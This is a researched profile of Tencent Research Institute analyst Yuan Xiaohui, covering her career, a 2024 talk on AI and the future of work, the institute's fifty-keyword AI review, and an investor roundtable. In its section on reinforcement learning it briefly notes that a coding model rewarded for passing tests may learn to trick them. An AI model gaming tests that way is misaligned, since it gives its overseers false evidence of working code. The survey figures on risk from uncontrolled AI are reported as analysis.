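# Yuan Xiaohui of the Tencent Research Institute: career, reports and public talks

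## Yuan Xiaohui's career and the Tencent Research Institute

Yuan Xiaohui (袁晓辉) is a researcher at the Tencent Research Institute who writes and speaks about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on work, companies and society. The institute is the policy and industry research arm of Tencent, the Chinese technology company best known for the messaging app WeChat. Much of Yuan's earlier work was about cities. According to ReThink's *Xiaohui Yuan*, a speaker biography from a sustainability event, she founded and ran an urban data company and wrote a book on planning science and technology cities.

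Yuan is one of the researchers whom large Chinese technology companies employ to explain to managers, officials and the public what AI is likely to do to jobs and industries, and what people should want from it. This work gets less notice outside China than the country's AI models and government rules. In 2024 she gave a talk on the future of work, which she alone signed. In 2025 the institute published a team-written report on AI trends, built around fifty keywords, and in June 2026 she took part in a forum on AI inside organisations. The signed talk is good evidence of what Yuan thinks, the team's report is weaker evidence, and a question that a moderator puts to a panel is hardly evidence at all.

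### What the institute does and who leads it

The institute grew out of Tencent's legal and policy work. Guo Kaitian, a senior vice president of Tencent, led its formation and chairs it, according to *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, a biography on the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's website. Guo joined Tencent in 2002 and since September 2007 has overseen functions including public policy, legal affairs, information security and public relations.

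Day-to-day direction falls to the dean, Jason Si (司晓), who is also a Tencent vice president. CUHK's *Jason Si*, a biography from another Hong Kong university, describes the job as overseeing industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, the governance of online platforms and frontier technology. Si is a lawyer by training. An undated conference biography, Stanford Law School's *Dean, Tencent Research Institute*, lists Si as both dean and Director of Public Policy. (Guo and Si also share an alma mater: Guo took a first degree in law at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, and Si a doctorate.)

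The Tencent Research Institute lists three fields of research on the website where its *人机友好空间导则* (2024) appeared: law and policy, digital society, and the industrial economy. The report, whose title means roughly "guidelines for human–machine-friendly spaces", is described there as the institute's first written for the future. The institute also runs standing projects on AI and society, trends in digital technology, and the city of the future. Its best-known project is probably Tech for Good (科技向善), which Si initiated and which has run since 2017. According to the institute's *Tech for Good*, the project aims to let new technology benefit most people and to have companies take responsibility for how others use their products. It consists of interviews with prominent people, surveys, case studies, an award and an annual forum. Si also organises an index of how far China has digitised and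 edits the journal *Internet Frontiers*.

Some of this output reaches officials. Si has published commentary in *Guangming Daily*, *Economic Daily* and *Study Times*. *Study Times* is the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party cadres. This makes the way the institute's staff frame questions worth attention, though Si's commentary doesn't show how far Yuan's own writing reaches.

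It is also a company institute, and this sometimes shows. *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (Si, 2024), published in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, discusses where AI models were heading and uses Tencent's own model family, Hunyuan (混元), as its main case. The abstract credits Tencent with breakthrough progress and Hunyuan with excellent performance. Si is a Tencent vice president, so readers can't tell from the article whether an outside scholar would have reached the same verdict. Yuan's 2024 talk, which the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu republished from the institute's WeChat account, shows less of the company's influence. It never mentions Hunyuan, and the AI products in it are American, such as OpenAI's o1 model and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. An employer's interests can still affect which futures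 a speaker treats as desirable. Yuan's argument that AI should help people rather than replace them may be right, but it also suits a company that sells AI tools.

### Who builds Tencent's models

Neither Yuan nor the institute trains models, though the English phrase "Tencent AI researcher" suggests someone who does. Tencent's engineering departments, which the company has reorganised twice in the past year, do that work.

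On 17 December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a researcher from OpenAI, as chief AI scientist under the CEO's office. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Yao answers directly to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, in that role. The other details here come from *54岁的马化腾旁边坐着28岁的姚顺雨，一个27岁创办腾讯，一个27岁入职* (2026), an article in the financial newspaper China Fund News (中国基金报). That December Tencent also set up departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and its data computing platform. Yao took charge of the infrastructure department, which works on training and running models efficiently, and of the department that developed Hunyuan's language models. In those two jobs Yao reported to Lu Shan, the president of Tencent's technology and engineering group. In July 2026 Tencent merged the language department with the one building Hunyuan's multimodal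 models (models that handle images, sound or video as well as text) to form a single Foundation Model Department, also led by Yao.

The people who decide how Hunyuan is trained report to the head of engineering and to the president. The institute is in a separate part of the company, under a chairman who is also responsible for policy, law and communications. Yuan explains how language models work from the outside, as a well-read analyst would, so her accounts are not a guide to Tencent's technical plans.

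### From city planning to AI

The fullest account of Yuan's career is on ReThink's site. It is undated but includes her "sustainability goals for 2024", so it must come from about that year. It gives her the title of doctor and refers to her as "she". It doesn't include her university, her degree subject or the year she joined Tencent, so the order of events before 2024 is partly guesswork.

Yuan has a substantial record in urban planning. She has written four academic books, including *Planning of Science and Technology Cities*, and more than forty papers. A science and technology city (科技城) is a district or new town that planners design around laboratories, universities and high-tech firms, in the hope that putting them close together will lead to more invention. She has also won a national second prize for urban planning design, which suggests that she did practical planning work as well,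 and she has reviewed papers for academic journals in China and abroad. This record makes a planning education likely but does not confirm a degree. A full list of her papers is hard to compile by searching for her name, which is common in China.

Data is the other thread. Yuan founded QuantUrban Tech and served as its chief executive. She sits on the urban big data committee of the China Urban Science Research Association, and she won a prize in a Shenzhen competition for applications built on the city's open data. She also worked on research projects about industrial innovation and smart cities for major Chinese cities, and helped to develop several urban data platforms. "Smart city" is the usual name for a city whose government uses sensors, networks and software to run services such as transport and energy. Someone who has spent years on such projects has already met, on a smaller scale,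 the question that runs through her later talks, namely what changes for people when software takes over part of how a place or an organisation works. (That link is an inference from the record. Yuan does not draw it in the biography.)

Yuan kept her interest in cities when she took up AI. ReThink's biography lists her recent interests as the effects of AI on the economy and society, innovation-driven planning, and smart cities. Her two goals for 2024 are both about Hong Kong. She wants businesses there to use AI to save energy and cut emissions in manufacturing, building management and transport. She also wants the city to be greener and more inclusive, with more green space, better public transport and places that all residents can reach and use.

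The institute suited someone with these interests because it already had a programme on cities. On 10 September 2020 it published a white paper, *WeCity Future City 2.0*, with Tencent Cloud and Tencent's government services business, according to Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times*. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, then in its first year. It argues that a city cannot predict every shock, and does better over the long run to build digital infrastructure first and rely on that to keep working when something unexpected happens. Its four slogans are to treat the citizen as a user, connection as a service, data as space and the city as a platform. This is recognisably the language of a company that sells cloud services to governments. The guidelines on human–machine-friendly spaces followed in September 2024. Yuan's background would suit work of this sort, but that does not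 establish that Yuan wrote any of it.

Her job titles are easier to follow from 2024. The byline on the talk that Huxiu republished calls her a senior expert (资深专家) of the institute. ReThink's biography also calls her Director of the institute's Innovation Research Center. By June 2026 she was deputy director and senior expert, according to the transcript of the forum on AI in organisations. "Senior expert" appears in all three sources and looks like a grade, while the other titles describe posts. It is unclear whether "deputy director" means deputy head of the whole institute or of one of its centres. The first seems likelier, since she was already in charge of a centre by about 2024, and a deputy's post in the same centre would have been a step down.

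Outside Tencent she co-founded a podcast called Fruitalk, and Xinhua, Reuters and NBC have featured her work.

### The terms Yuan uses

Yuan's talks are for general audiences, and she explains most of her terms in them. Her explanations in the 2024 talk on Huxiu are a reasonable starting point, with a few additions.

A large language model is an AI system that produces language. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, from the text before it. Yuan points out how much comes from such a simple rule. She compares it with ants and bees, which each follow simple rules yet together build complex nests and hives.

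The scaling law is why developers build ever larger models. As Yuan puts it, performance keeps improving as models get more training text, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) and more computing power for training. Researchers usually express this as a power law. If L is a model's average prediction error, measured above the floor that no model can get below, and C is the computing power, then L is proportional to C^(−α), where α is a small positive number. Because α is small, each cut in the error by a given fraction requires multiplying the computing power by the same large factor, so further gains become increasingly expensive.

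Yuan closely links the scaling law to emergence, by which she means abilities that large models have and smaller ones lacked, such as writing out a chain of reasoning. It helps to separate the two ideas more than she does. The scaling law describes a smooth fall in average error, and that curve alone can't be used to predict which skills will appear or at what model size. Someone can accept the scaling law and still doubt that skills appear suddenly.

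Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can, though definitions vary. Yuan describes the path to AGI using five stages set out by OpenAI. In order, they are chatbots, "reasoners" that work through hard problems step by step, agents, "innovators" and "organizations". Her example of a reasoner was the then-new o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to think for longer before answering. She presents the stages as one possible path, which is sensible because they are one company's scheme. They also sort systems by the role they could fill, without giving any test for when a system has reached a stage.

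The third stage matters most for Yuan's later work. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, using software tools. Yuan defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do based on its goal and then acts, with some autonomy throughout. A robot she describes in the same talk follows this sequence, although she uses it to illustrate AI with a physical body. The robot detects a spilled drink, works out which nearby objects could help and what steps the job needs, then picks up a sponge, finds the spill and wipes it. A software agent follows the same sequence using files and programs instead of physical objects.

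Yuan uses the term "human–machine symbiosis" (人机共生) for a future in which AI helps people create and does not replace them. The term is as much a hope as a description. In this future, a person has the idea, the AI helps carry it out, and the value of the result depends on whether other people like it.

The institute uses the terms "super-individual" and "super-team" for a person or small group whose output AI greatly increases. Yuan had already described the idea in the 2024 talk, saying that people who use AI as a "second brain" become "super producers" (超级生产者) and that some of them run a company with no other staff.

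## A 2024 talk on three futures for human work

Yuan gave her fullest account of AI and work in a talk in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou in southern China. The text Huxiu republished has her name but no date or event name. The event was evidently a gathering about AI, since Yuan tells the audience that before the meeting she typed a prompt into an AI music generator, welcoming everyone to Nansha to discuss the future world of AI. She also calls OpenAI's o1 model recent and refers to an institute report from 2024 as this year's. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, which puts the talk in the last four months of that year.

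Yuan is the talk's only credited author, but some of its vocabulary is also used by her employer, the Tencent Research Institute. She describes AI as a "machine external brain" (机器外脑), a phrase from the title of a 2024 report on ten trends in large models that she helped write for the institute and its partners. Jason Si, the institute's dean, wrote about "super producers" and one-person companies in nearly the same words in a September 2024 article. That month the institute also used "human–machine symbiosis" in the headline of an announcement. The passages that Yuan marks as her own guesses are therefore better evidence of her personal views than the slogans are.

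### How soon

The talk begins with OpenAI's five stages towards AGI. Yuan expected agents to become useful in more settings within a year or two. She cited unnamed experts who predicted that the last two stages, "innovators" and "organizations", would arrive in five to ten years, or roughly 2029 to 2034.

AI innovators came early in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

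Specialists had been more cautious than Yuan's experts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers in autumn 2023 when various tasks would become feasible for AI. The combined forecast was 22 years for proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that their median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, such a problem by 2040. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory or a customer, so early success there doesn't mean that AI will invent medicines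 or products equally early.

Yuan takes her longer-range dates from the same survey by Grace and colleagues. She credits it to a laboratory of the University of California, Berkeley, though her footnote names AI Impacts, the organisation behind it, which is in the city of Berkeley but is not part of the university. She also gives the number of researchers as 2,000, but the survey had 2,778 respondents. Despite these small errors, she reports the main figures correctly, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines outperform people at every task. She is vaguer about 2028, saying that AI has about a 50% chance of breakthroughs and a leading position in several fields. The survey's forecast was for particular tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch or writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

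How reliable these dates are depends partly on how the survey produced them. Each respondent matched three probabilities to three years, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve F_i(t) to each person's answers, giving that person's probability that the milestone arrives by year t. They then averaged the curves to get the combined forecast, F(t) = (1/n) × ΣF_i(t), so "50% by 2047" means that this average reaches one half in 2047. A minority of respondents can strongly affect the early part of the combined curve. If a fifth of them gave a 50% chance by 2027 and everyone else gave zero, the combined forecast for 2027 would be 10%.

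Yuan also correctly reports that the chance of AI overtaking people in all human jobs passes 50% only after 2100, in 2116. She doesn't mention how odd this is next to 2047, the date for tasks. One question was about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the other was about every *occupation*, which is more or less a bundle of tasks. Both were about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of nearly seventy years, but suspect that the wording accounts for at least part of it. Wording also affected the "every task" forecast. People who had to name a year for a given probability put the midpoint 17 years away, while people who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away, so 2047 is a rough indication at best.

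A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a similar date for a different milestone, based on answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting).

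In most respects this is an easier target than the one in Yuan's source, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. That should mean an earlier date, but the experts' date is slightly later. The condition pushes it later still, since multiplying the 80% by the half that falls before 2050 gives only about a 40% chance by then. The target is harder in one respect, because the institute asked about a product on sale that most of its panel recognises as AGI, while Grace and colleagues asked only about what a well-funded laboratory could build. Yuan's 2047 is within the range of expert opinion, but the two surveys don't confirm each other.

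Yuan leaves out the survey's findings on danger. Grace and colleagues asked in three ways about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% from AI advances in general, 5% from AI advances within a hundred years, and 10% from people's inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The researchers warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and this caution also applies to the dates Yuan quoted.

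None of her three futures includes an AI that people fail to control. She must have known about the subject, since the ten-trends report she worked on has a chapter on aligning AI with people, which its contents page links to the future of AGI. Si's article advises against "blindly magnifying" risks that may appear in future, so the omission fits her employer's position. She may also have left the subject out because the talk was about work.

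### AI in every industry

In the first scenario, the present trend continues and AI assists every industry. Yuan supports this with a 2024 report by the Tencent Research Institute, whose staff began the research in August 2023 and interviewed over a hundred experts across more than ten industries. Advertising and software were ahead because they had good data and work that suits large language models. Agriculture, energy, construction and manufacturing were still experimenting. Yuan attributes their slowness to hallucination, the models' tendency to produce plausible but false statements, which matters more in work closely tied to the physical world.

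Within an industry, AI is spreading faster in research and design, and in sales and marketing, than in production. Plotted with research and design on the left, production in the middle, and sales and marketing on the right, the rate of adoption forms a smile-shaped curve. (Business writers already used "smile curve" for a similar picture of where companies earn most of their profit.) In construction, for instance, AI helps draw floor plans and site layouts well before it plays much part in the building work. Si's explanation, in his preface to the report, is that AI has the most effect on knowledge-intensive work, as in education, research and design. It probably also helps that mistakes in design do less harm, since a designer can throw away a bad drawing, while an error on a production line may stop the line.

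The evidence for the curve is decent but soft. It comes from a hundred or so interviews across more than ten industries, about ten for each, and records experts' impressions rather than a count of companies using AI. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告(2024 年)* (2024), the annual AI report of a Chinese state research institute, also describes the adoption of large models as fast at both ends of the industrial chain. A March 2024 report on manufacturing by the Tencent Research Institute and others distinguishes large models, whose use follows a U shape, from smaller specialised models, whose use follows an inverted U. The dip in the middle is therefore specific to large models, but Yuan speaks of "AI" in general, which makes it sound as if factories use less AI than they do.

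She says AI cut the time to make images for an advert from two or three days to ten minutes, which is about a hundred times faster or more, assuming eight-hour days. But according to Si's article, Tencent's image generator makes creating advertising material more than ten times as efficient. The two figures may measure different things. Perhaps one is for a single picture and the other for a whole job.

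### AI replaces human work

For the second scenario, Yuan shows a picture of a rising sea. The land represents what people do well, and the water represents AI, which has already reached translation, driving and chess. Science and art are on high ground, but AI has begun to reach them too. Yuan says that China has tens of millions of couriers, drivers and programmers, and that AI may affect all of their jobs. She fears that society will split, as people who use AI well grow richer and those without the access, money or ability to learn it fall behind. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 71% of AI researchers thought that AI's worsening of economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. They seemed less concerned than Yuan about programmers. When asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over completely, they most often named computer and mathematical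 jobs.

One proposed answer is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every adult. Yuan says OpenAI has tested the idea by paying people on low incomes either $50 or $1,000 a month. According to her, the people who got $1,000 worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, earned about $1,500 less a year, spent more on basic needs, and were more likely to spend money helping others.

OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation separate from OpenAI, ran the study. The two are easy to confuse because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also founded OpenResearch, as The 19th (2024) reported. According to OpenResearch's *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*, a third of the 3,000 participants received $1,000 a month for three years and the rest received $50. Those receiving $50 were the control group, and the payment was meant to keep them engaged with the study.

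*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports how the payments affected work. Recipients of the $1,000 were chosen at random, so differences between them and the control group are good evidence of the money's effect. In the revised results, recipients' income excluding the payments was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's, and they worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Yuan spoke more than a year before this revision, so her lower income figure need not be a mistake. However, her wording suggests that recipients' own earnings fell from one year to the next, whereas these results are differences from a control group, and wages were rising for both groups at the time.

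Yuan moves from the trial to the film *WALL-E*, in which robots do all the work and people sit in chairs, watching screens and shopping. She calls this a possible future but not one that "we" want. The trial gives little support to this picture. A payment worth about 40% of household income reduced earnings and hours by 5 to 6%, which Vivalt and colleagues call a moderate effect. The trial also could not test her scenario properly. Its participants were aged 21 to 40, could still find jobs and knew that the money would stop. At least the last two conditions would not hold in a country where machines had taken most of the jobs.

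Some of the other results fit less well with the future Yuan prefers. The recipients spent most of their freed time on leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business, but the researchers found no significant rise in the number who did, and no increase in time spent on self-improvement. The recipients felt better in the first year, then returned to the control group's level. OpenResearch cautions that cash alone cannot make up for chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

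### Human–machine symbiosis

Yuan argues for the third scenario, which starts with energy. She expects that controlled nuclear fusion may mature within a few decades, and mentions that Helion has promised Microsoft 50 megawatts of fusion power by 2028. (This promise is weak evidence that the technology will work, and a large conventional nuclear reactor produces about twenty times as much power.) Cheap energy and cheap machine intelligence would then speed each other up, and might together bring the "post-scarcity" world that Bill Gates and Altman have discussed. Gates remarked that good teachers, doctors and ideas have always been scarce and that he could hardly imagine life otherwise. Altman thought people would still find new things to do.

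Yuan argues that scarcity makes people compete and put efficiency first. Without scarcity, they would need another source of value, and she looks for one in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety up through friendship and esteem to self-actualisation, the fulfilment of one's abilities. She reasons that industry met the needs at the bottom and the information age met those for social contact and learning, so the age of AI may meet those at the top, though she admits that the inference is not quite apt. She then links productive activities to a stronger sense of self-fulfilment through four "happiness hormones" such as dopamine, and suggests that this is why making something feels better than watching short videos. She mentions research findings without citing any, and calls the idea "only my current hypothesis".

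Yuan uses a stationery shop in Tokyo's Ginza district to support the economic step in her argument, that varied demand leads to varied production. She says the shop fills a whole building, and even a simple greeting card comes in dozens of designs, because customers have different tastes and will pay for what suits them. If AI lets anyone turn an idea into a product, many more people could make things for small groups of buyers. She illustrates this with a short film of high-heeled shoes that an AI designed from people's prompts.

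Yuan's last topic is the organisation of work, which she explains through transaction costs, the time and money that people spend finding each other, agreeing terms and making sure that the work gets done. In the industrial age, companies lowered these costs by hiring employees. Internet platforms such as Taobao and Didi lowered them by connecting individuals and small teams with customers. She imagines a third form, a platform where people choose AI agents to help carry out their ideas and then find buyers for the results. "This is only my conception," she adds. She does not mention that part of it already existed at her own company. According to Si's article, Tencent had launched Yuanqi (腾讯元器) in May 2024, a service on which users create AI agents and distribute them through Tencent's apps.

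### Would varied demand pay enough people?

Yuan never estimates how many people could make a living from personalised creative work. Their share of the workforce would be roughly s × k, where s is the share of consumer spending that goes on such goods and k is the share of the price that reaches the maker after materials, AI services and the platform's fee. This assumes that makers earn an average wage and that all consumer spending comes out of wages. With s at 10% and k at 60%, makers would be 6% of workers. For them to be half the workforce at the same k, people would have to spend 83% of their money on these goods. The number of designs doesn't affect the result, so a shop stocking dozens of different greeting cards doesn't support dozens of card designers unless people also spend more on cards.

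Abundance could raise s a lot. If food, housing and energy became very cheap, people would have more money left for things they merely like, which is the best argument for Yuan's scenario. But the calculation assumes that buyers earn wages. If machines have taken most other jobs, buyers need another source of income, such as returns from owning the machines or payments from the state. The third scenario may then need the basic income that Yuan discussed under the second.

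Another problem is that Yuan wants people to move into design and other creative work, which is at the ends of the smile curve, where she says AI spreads fastest. If a designer can make an advert's images a hundred times faster, demand for those images has to grow a hundredfold to keep the same number of designers equally busy (or tenfold, on Si's more modest figure). AI also makes it easier for customers to do without a designer, just as Yuan made her song for the Nansha meeting by typing a prompt, without commissioning a musician.

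Some buyers will still care that a person made the thing. Grace and colleagues excluded such cases from their milestones, telling respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Machines could therefore reach every milestone in that survey and still leave some paid work for people, though nobody knows how much. Yuan's argument about livelihoods depends on how much remains, but her argument about fulfilment doesn't, because people can enjoy making things without selling them.

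She closes by saying that AI's ultimate value "is certainly not to replace people" but to make them better, and she predicts that the platforms that give people a sense of worth will win. It is easy to agree with the first claim as a view of what AI should be for. But she gives no reason why the market would reward such platforms. Employers often pay for the software, and they may care more about the wage bill than about anyone's sense of worth.

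## Following AI trends: the fifty-keyword report and a roundtable on agents

In January 2025, the Tencent Research Institute published a review of the past year in AI, built around fifty keywords. Yuan and Li Ruilong planned it, and both were also on its four-person research team, with Cao Shiyi and Xu Siyan. Jason Si was one of three advisers and signed the preface. None of the fifty entries has a byline, so the judgements in them are the team's, and an outsider can't tell which entries Yuan drafted.

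### How the team made the cards

The review grew out of the institute's news service. Its staff published a daily digest of ten AI developments, a weekly list of fifty keywords with a clickable index, and short explanatory videos. Over the year, this work and related research produced a database of more than 300,000 Chinese characters on AI progress. The staff chose fifty keywords from it in eight technical areas. Foundation models (the large general models that other products build on), agents, robots, and AI on phones and other devices got seven each. Video and 3D generation got six each, and images and coding assistants five each.

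Every keyword has a page with a "fast thinking" card and a "slow thinking" analysis, terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. For the fast card, an AI system produced a definition, a picture and a slogan, while the staff wrote the prompts and judged the results. For the slow analysis, the team took ideas from its roundtables and research and used AI to help sort them into lettered observations, a "logical chain" and a few "insights".

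The report includes a key to the symbols in its logical chains. "p → q" means that p is a sufficient condition for q, "∧" means "and", "∀" means "for all" and "∃" means "there exists". The key also gives three rules of inference, including transitivity (if p leads to q and q leads to r, then p leads to r). The team uses the notation loosely. On the first image card, "next character → next pixel" means only that a technique for text spread to pictures. Several cards also use "∨", the sign for "or", which is missing from the key.

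### The card on the scaling law

The card on the scaling law shows what the method can and can't do. Its subject is pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The team starts from four observations:

- A: Pre-training will run into a bottleneck.
- B: Data can grow only so fast.
- C: The traditional way of scaling is hard to sustain.
- D: New technical routes urgently need exploring.

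The chain then has three steps. First, the team writes that A ∧ B leads to a predicament, relying on Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared data to fossil fuel. The internet holds a limited amount of it, and computing power is growing faster. The team generalises this as "∀(scaling up) → ∃(data limits ∧ diminishing returns)". Next, C leads to a turning point, where models move from matching patterns to reasoning. Finally, D leads to several possible routes: more autonomous agents, synthetic data (text or images that rules or other models generate), more computing when a model answers, and methods from biology. The team concludes that new growth may come from biology as well as physics, through a kind of scaling that resembles human evolution.

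This isn't a proof by the report's own rules. Transitivity requires each step to start where the previous one ended, but "predicament" is not C and "turning point" is not D. The need for new routes should be the conclusion, but it already appears as observation D. A also means almost the same thing as C.

A better argument is hiding in the card, though, and a form of the scaling law that separates model size from data brings it out. L is again the average prediction error, n is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data:

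L = E + a/n^α + b/d^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are positive constants. If d stops growing, a developer can still shrink the middle term towards zero by making n as large as money allows, but the error never falls below E + b/d^β. Estimates of β are around 0.3, so halving the last term takes about ten times as much data. A developer who has already used most of the good text on the internet can make few more such increases. So the first half of the conclusion follows: if data is limited, larger training runs will bring smaller and smaller gains.

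The second half needs more support, because new methods are necessary only if developers have run out of ways to extend the old one, such as filtering text better, reusing it or buying private archives. Synthetic data is an awkward item on the team's list because it is more data. If it works well, observation B gets weaker and the old scaling can continue. In its separate card on synthetic data, the team is more careful and warns that quantity alone won't produce better models. None of the four observations supports the suggestion about biology.

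The bottleneck also seems to apply mainly to text. Elsewhere in the report, the team writes that the scaling law is just starting to work for images, where models had grown from 800 million to 12 billion parameters, and that large-scale training is the key to good video.

Some people in China were expressing doubts about scale that month. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent Chinese AI researcher, argued in an interview that the country should also explore "small data" and models of human cognition. Another writer, Yuan Yuan (2025), summarised the interview in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

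### What happened next

Yuan wrote a follow-up of sorts under her own name, the first chapter of Tencent Research Institute's *「共生伙伴」2025人工智能十大趋势报告* (2025), a report on ten AI trends whose title refers to AI as a "symbiotic partner". Her main claim is that the purpose of reinforcement learning has changed.

Developers first used reinforcement learning to make language models' answers helpful and harmless, by rewarding the answers people preferred. By 2025 they were also using it on a large scale with rewards based on what a computer can check, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program works. Yuan describes this as a move from what "sounds right" to what "is right". She explains that it works because checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. A model can make many attempts, and the training reinforces those that pass.

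She cites an agent with 7 billion parameters that learned by trial and error and outperformed a 671-billion-parameter model that relied on prompts at machine-learning engineering. The smaller model was a specialist, however, while the larger was a generalist. In another chapter, Cao reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, with access to a Python interpreter, scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition.

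The team was right that new methods would matter, and two of its routes, autonomous agents and using more computing power when answering, did well in 2025. But this was less of a forecast than it looks, because OpenAI's o1 was already out and the team had already called reinforcement learning the new paradigm on the same report's "slow thinking" card.

It is harder to say whether pre-training has slowed. Progress as a whole clearly didn't stall, since an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, but we can't tell from that result how much came from pre-training and how much from what followed it. Finding out would require varying one while holding the other fixed. Yuan's chapter gives a reason not to dismiss pre-training, which is that reinforcement learning "activates" reasoning ability the model already has from that stage. She also makes the much stronger claim that long training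 can create solution methods the original model lacked entirely. Supporting that claim requires ruling out that the original model would have found the same method with enough attempts, and she names no study that did so.

This part of her chapter is headed "from alignment to creation". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Yuan treats it mostly as the earlier use of reinforcement learning, which slightly oversimplifies it. Checking that a maths answer is correct doesn't test whether the model is harmless, and a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to trick them. She discusses neither problem, but she does address safety in medicine, where trial and error on patients is unacceptable. She describes methods that learn from past records and keep treatments within limits that clinicians have validated.

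### Safety among the fifty keywords

None of the fifty keywords is devoted to alignment. Five come near to safety in some way:

| Keyword | What the team says about safety |
|---|---|
| Cloud sandbox | An isolated place to run AI-written code, with limits on resources and live monitoring |
| Social simulation | Simulated people raise questions of accuracy, bias, privacy and ethics |
| Agent benchmarks | Tests should cover reliability and error rates, along with speed and cost |
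| Screen reading | An AI that reads and operates a phone's screen creates new risks to data and privacy |
| Privacy computing | Computers can work together on data while it stays encrypted |

Most of this is about protecting data or whether a product works. The sandbox card comes closest to the problem of controlling an AI system, but the team soon turns to how it expects sandboxes to change from tools for checking code into "incubators" for agents. It presents the shift from controlled execution to autonomous collaboration as progress. The team doesn't mention human oversight on the cards for autonomous execution and self-evolving agents. The slogan on the card for agent applications ends with a phrase meaning roughly "all obey human orders", but the team doesn't explain how developers would achieve this.

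The institute's 2024 trends report covered alignment, so a likely reason the keywords leave it out is that the team sorted them by type of product, and alignment isn't a product.

### The roundtable on investment and applications

Some of the thinking behind the slow cards came from roundtables. Yuan had moderated one on 12 April 2024, at a seminar on AI and society that the institute held with two partners. Geopolitechs published an English transcript, *Investment trends and application directions in AI*. Her guests were Wu Shichun, founding partner of the investment firm Plum Ventures; Fan Ling, a professor at Tongji University and head of the marketing technology company Tezign; and Zhou Jian, head of Lanma Technology, which builds agents for businesses. All three had a financial stake in the field, and they mostly described their own customers when discussing who was buying.

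Yuan first asked Zhou how AI agents differ from robotic process automation, older software that imitates a person's clicks to move data between programs. Zhou answered that the older tools couldn't interpret the documents they handled. His example was a bank's letter of credit, in which one cell of a table may contain an instruction to audit the letter by certain rules. Earlier software couldn't act on such an instruction, but a language model can read it, write code to carry it out and run the code.

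She then asked about "AI-native" businesses, those that could not exist without AI. Wu estimated that they made up 30 to 40% of the AI projects he saw, and thought none was as strong as the companies that smartphones had made possible, such as Didi. When Yuan brought up companion apps, Wu replied that the next generation of models could easily replace them. Zhou was calmer when she asked whether GPT-5, then unreleased, might overtake his company. He said a better model would improve his agents but still wouldn't have a customer's internal data and procedures. The answers are compatible, since Wu was talking mainly about consumer apps and Zhou about software inside companies.

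They differed more over who would pay. Zhou recommended starting with finance and energy, and said that retailers and manufacturers had too little profit to invest. Fan saw openings in cosmetics, clothing and other consumer goods, where AI could assist sales staff, and Wu said large retail brands had money to spend. Yuan cited the institute's industry survey, in which finance was clearly ahead. This was her longest statement of the session, and since it reported a study, the transcript contains little about her own opinions.

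The sharpest disagreement came after Yuan mentioned a view that AI might rescue China's struggling business-software companies by making it cheap to tailor a product to each customer. Fan doubted this. He said that in marketing, producing the content takes perhaps less than 10% of the time and cost, and communication takes most of the rest. An AI system can make a poster in moments, but if a manager then wants larger lettering, a person has to make the change. By Fan's estimate, even the hundredfold speed-up for advertising images that Yuan described later that year in Nansha would save less than a tenth of the total time.

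Zhou thought that AI could cut the cost of tailoring software to a tenth, and said his company was already reusing its applications from one large bank to the next. Such reuse is probably easier in his field because, unlike poster design, judging a company's finances involves many standards set by regulators and industry norms, so much of what one bank needs will suit another.

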